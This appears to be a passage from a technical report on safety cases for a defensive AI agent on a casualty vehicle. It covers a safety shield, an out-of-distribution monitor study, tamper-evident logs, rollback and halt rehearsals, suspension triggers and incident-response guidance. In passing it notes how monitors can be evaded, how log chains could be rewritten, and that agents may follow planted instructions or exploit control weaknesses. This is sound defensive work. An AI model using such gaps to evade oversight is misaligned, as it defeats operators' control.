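P(failure) = Σ_c P(c) × P(failure | c)

Here c is a set of conditions, such as the terrain, the state of the radio link and the type of attack. In a test, the team sets the probabilities P(c). In service, an attacker who can create the worst conditions at will can raise the failure rate to the largest P(failure | c).

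Suppose the agent always fails when two sources send false GPS messages and the radio link drops during a reset, and never fails otherwise. If that combination occurs in one simulated mission in 20,000, the team has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 trials without meeting it. The resulting bound of one in 10,000 on the failure rate would be correct if conditions arose at random, but an attacker who discovers the combination can recreate it on every mission and every vehicle that runs the same software.

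Deliberately searching for bad conditions is much better than sampling at random, but testers still can't show that they have found the worst one.

Separate limits make the argument depend less on that search. For the brake controller, the team can assume that an attacker always makes the agent request a reset at the worst moment. Even then, an injury requires the shield to let the request through. Under the draft rules, the shield checks seven conditions: the age of the request, the operator's approval, the age of the speed reading, the speed, level ground, a clear area, and no loading under way. Each condition either holds or doesn't, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and only one should permit the reset. A tester can try all 128, along with values just above and below each threshold, whereas a neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all.

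Analysis has to cover what those tests leave out, including whether an attacker can fake the shield's inputs or reach the brake controller by another route. The claim about benefit still depends on trials.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Once the vehicle is in service, the team needs to know when it meets conditions that the safety evidence doesn't cover. Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos built a monitor for this purpose and tested it on a simulated office network of 13 computers (*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, 2025). There were two attackers, one that explored the network section by section and one that went straight for the most important server.

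The researchers first recorded how the network changed while the trained agent defended it, running 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker. In use, the monitor looks up the network's previous state and the agent's last action. The monitor treats the new state as unfamiliar unless, in the recordings, the probability of that state following the previous state and action was above a chosen threshold.

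They then ran 1,000 more episodes against each attacker and counted those with at least one unfamiliar step.

| Threshold | Exploring attacker | Direct attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The monitor had already recorded both attackers, so these alarms are effectively false. With the threshold at zero, the monitor flags only changes it has never recorded, and the false-alarm rate is low. Raising the threshold even slightly makes the monitor nearly useless. For 20 casualty vehicles making 40 journeys a day between them, 15 false alarms per 1,000 journeys would mean about four a week, which a team could probably investigate.

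In another test, the exploring attacker switched to the direct strategy partway through, and the monitor flagged the switch at the next step. When the agent restored the affected computer before changing its own policy, each episode had at most two unfamiliar steps. Without the restoration, the network kept entering unfamiliar states. The monitor also detected a switch to a strategy the agent had no policy for, but many more unfamiliar steps followed.

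Samaddar and colleagues conclude that the monitor can assure safety, which seems too strong a claim to base on a simulated network with two scripted attackers. An attack that resembles recorded traffic would not trigger the monitor. Using the same response on a vehicle would be dangerous, since restoring a component might mean resetting the brake controller just because the situation is new. The vehicle should switch to one of its prepared safe states instead. The vehicle's monitor would also need to compare ranges of values, because an exact combination of speed, slope and position hardly ever occurs twice.

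### Keeping a record that an intruder cannot quietly edit

After an alarm or an accident, the team needs to know what the agent received and what it did. Kang and colleagues would log the alerts, the possible actions and their confidence scores, the commands sent, any human overrides, and the versions of the model and its rules. The casualty vehicle's log should also include the shield's wired sensor readings, since network logs may contain false speeds.

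A hash chain makes changes to the log visible. A hash function H turns any record into a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. Each new code also includes the previous one:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Changing one old record therefore changes its code and every later code. An intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate the chain, so the vehicle should send its latest code to the base whenever the radio works. Kang and colleagues also recommend a one-way connection to the log store for high-impact agents, so that the agent can add records but not change existing ones.

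Under one criterion, the evidence is sufficient if at least 95% of the required items are available after an incident. This is risky because the missing 5% could include the command that started the reset. The team should name the few records that must always survive and treat the loss of any one as a failure.

### Rehearsing rollback and halting

The draft rules let the agent isolate a module and reconnect it after a clean restart, but a software update can break that procedure without anyone noticing. Kang and colleagues would therefore rehearse the rollback of every reversible action and measure how long it takes to restore a safe state. If the rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses the authority to take that action automatically until a retest succeeds. For example, a team that allows 10 seconds to reconnect the laser scanner should withdraw the agent's permission to isolate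 it automatically if a rehearsal takes 40 seconds.

They also want a qualified operator to have at least two independent ways to halt the agent. On the casualty vehicle, these could be a radio command and a switch on the hull. During jamming, only the switch would work, and the wounded passenger may be unable to reach it. The service claim therefore needs an automatic way to reduce the agent's authority, which the shield could provide.

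### SecODD's seven due-care conditions

Kang and colleagues combine these checks with others in what they call a Mitigation Safe Harbor. Despite the name, it gives no legal immunity. It is a way to judge whether an organisation took proper care, and an organisation qualifies only if it meets all seven conditions:

1. It declares a versioned operating domain and a list of forbidden actions.
2. It authorises high-impact actions in advance and provides for human review within a set time.
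3. Independent evaluators test the agent inside its declared domain, by attacking it and by running it in shadow mode, where it proposes actions without carrying them out.
4. It keeps tamper-evident logs.
5. It installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. It maintains several override channels and rehearses overrides and rollback on a published schedule.
7. It reports incidents to the responsible registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

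An advisory agent doesn't need to qualify. An agent that takes reversible actions needs a risk assessment and controls for overrides, logs, rollback and updates. High-impact agents must meet every requirement, including formal authorisation and proof that someone can pay for the damage they might cause.

The list would make a good checklist for the service claim, but it is too weak to be the whole safety case. It doesn't require a hazard analysis or a physical limit, so an organisation could meet all seven conditions with an agent that resets brakes on a slope. Independent testing within the declared domain would also miss what happens outside it, which SACE treats as a separate part of the case.

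### Retesting after a change

Installing an update by the vendor's deadline can conflict with the need to retest. Dstl advises retesting after any change to the data, the algorithm or the hardware, because tests mainly give confidence in the combination tested. Even an unchanged policy may behave differently on a vehicle's computer than on the hardware used to train it. Dstl notes that, to save space, vehicle computers sometimes store numbers less precisely than the training hardware does, which could change a close decision between stopping and driving on.

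A well-organised safety case shows which evidence a change affects.

| Change | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Tests of benefit, and the monitor's record of familiar conditions |
| New version of a language model | The same, plus attempts to mislead it with planted text |
| New computer for the agent | Tests of benefit and timing on that computer |
| New sensor or vehicle module | Hazard analysis, simulator and tests of benefit; shield tests if the shield uses it |
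| Changed shield rule | Hazard analysis of the rule, and all the shield tests |
| New terrain or type of mission | Hazard analysis and operating domain first, then tests of benefit |

The scheme cannot work if a supplier replaces the language model behind an online service without warning, so the contract should fix the model version and require notice of changes. If an urgent update cannot wait for full retesting, the team can install it and restrict the agent to giving advice and logging until the tests are complete.

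### When to suspend the agent's authority

The team should agree on the triggers before deployment, when nobody is under pressure to keep a vehicle running. Several of the triggers below are SecODD rules adapted to the casualty vehicle.

| Trigger | Immediate response | What restores authority |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a forbidden action | The shield refuses, and the agent may only log and make short blocks for the rest of the mission | An explanation from the logs, and a retest |
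| The agent needlessly isolates the same type of module twice in a month | The agent may only advise on isolating that module | A corrected detector or rule, and a retest |
| A rollback rehearsal fails | The whole fleet loses that action | A successful rehearsal |
| The log chain breaks | The agent may only log, and the team treats the vehicle as compromised | Inspection and clean software |
| The software version does not match the approved one | The agent does not start | The approved version, or a case for the new one |
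| The agent injures someone or nearly does | The whole fleet loses the action involved | An independent review |

The shield and the separate route monitor must keep working whenever the agent is suspended. An attacker may have triggered the suspension to remove the agent, so the vehicle also needs a way to reach safety without the agent.

### Preparing for an incident

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary advice on what to do when an AI agent exceeds its authority. It mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" (SI) agents, but says the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents. The ten practices fall into five stages.

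| Stage | Practices | A use on the casualty vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond | Halt drills with the medics and the operator |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors | An alert for any request the shield refuses |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Contain and shut down the activity | Copy the logs before restoring any module |
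| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent | Repeat the shield tests before the next mission |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with those affected. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly | Warn other units that use the same agent |

Among other preparations, the agencies advise giving the agent only the access its task requires, stating its limits clearly, and building ways to stop it quickly. Designers should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in the controls. The agencies also advise using AI systems to attack these controls only where an action outside the agreed scope could not harm critical systems. That would rule out testing the shield of a vehicle with an attacking agent while a patient is on board.

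The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits, such as unauthorised use of physical actuators. If an agent follows instructions planted by an attacker, the agencies count its actions as instructed, so the definition excludes this case. But a vehicle that stops on a railway crossing is in the same danger whether the agent made a mistake or obeyed an attacker, so the team should use one response plan for both.

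NIST, NSA and CISA also define near-misses as events that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. Near-misses are especially useful evidence because serious accidents should be too rare to learn from. If the safety case assumes one unsafe reset request a year and the logs contain five in a month, the team knows the assumption is wrong before anyone gets hurt.

It is less clear who has to act on such a finding. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a May meeting, lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, among other matters, as still needing clarification. Until those responsibilities are clarified, the army and its supplier should agree in their contract who investigates, who can suspend the fleet and who warns other customers.

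### Whether people can run the plant by hand

Many plants rely on human operators as the last fallback. Suspending a defending agent leaves the ordinary controls running, so operators need to run the process by hand only if an attack, or the agent's response to it, disables the central control system.

The SANS Institute, a security training company, asked 696 industrial security practitioners whether their critical processes could continue safe production that way for more than 48 hours. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that only 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. The remaining 11% presumably could not.

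Some processes need only a few hours of manual operation to shut down safely, so the result doesn't mean that 85% of plants would fail. According to *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* (Hinton, 2026), the figures are also the respondents' own estimates, from a survey that seven security vendors sponsored. The 40% who did not know are at least as worrying for a safety case, because a case cannot rely on a fallback that nobody has checked.

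Senior executives were far more confident in a separate, smaller SANS survey. All who answered expected production to continue if an attack took over the company's office IT, and 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The two groups answered different questions, so the results are not directly comparable. The executives also reported that only 58% of their incident exercises required plant managers and frontline operators to take part, although these are the people who would have to run the process. Hinton reports that in the main survey, 29% of organisations tested their resilience plans at least once a year and 16% had never formally tested them.

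Staffing is another weakness. Zorz reports that 68% of respondents said losing one or two veteran employees would delay the response or create severe operational risk. A plant's exercise should therefore include a night shift without its most experienced operator. If that shift can run the process safely by hand for six hours, the plant can claim six hours of manual operation in its safety case, and the agent should not isolate the central controls for longer than that.
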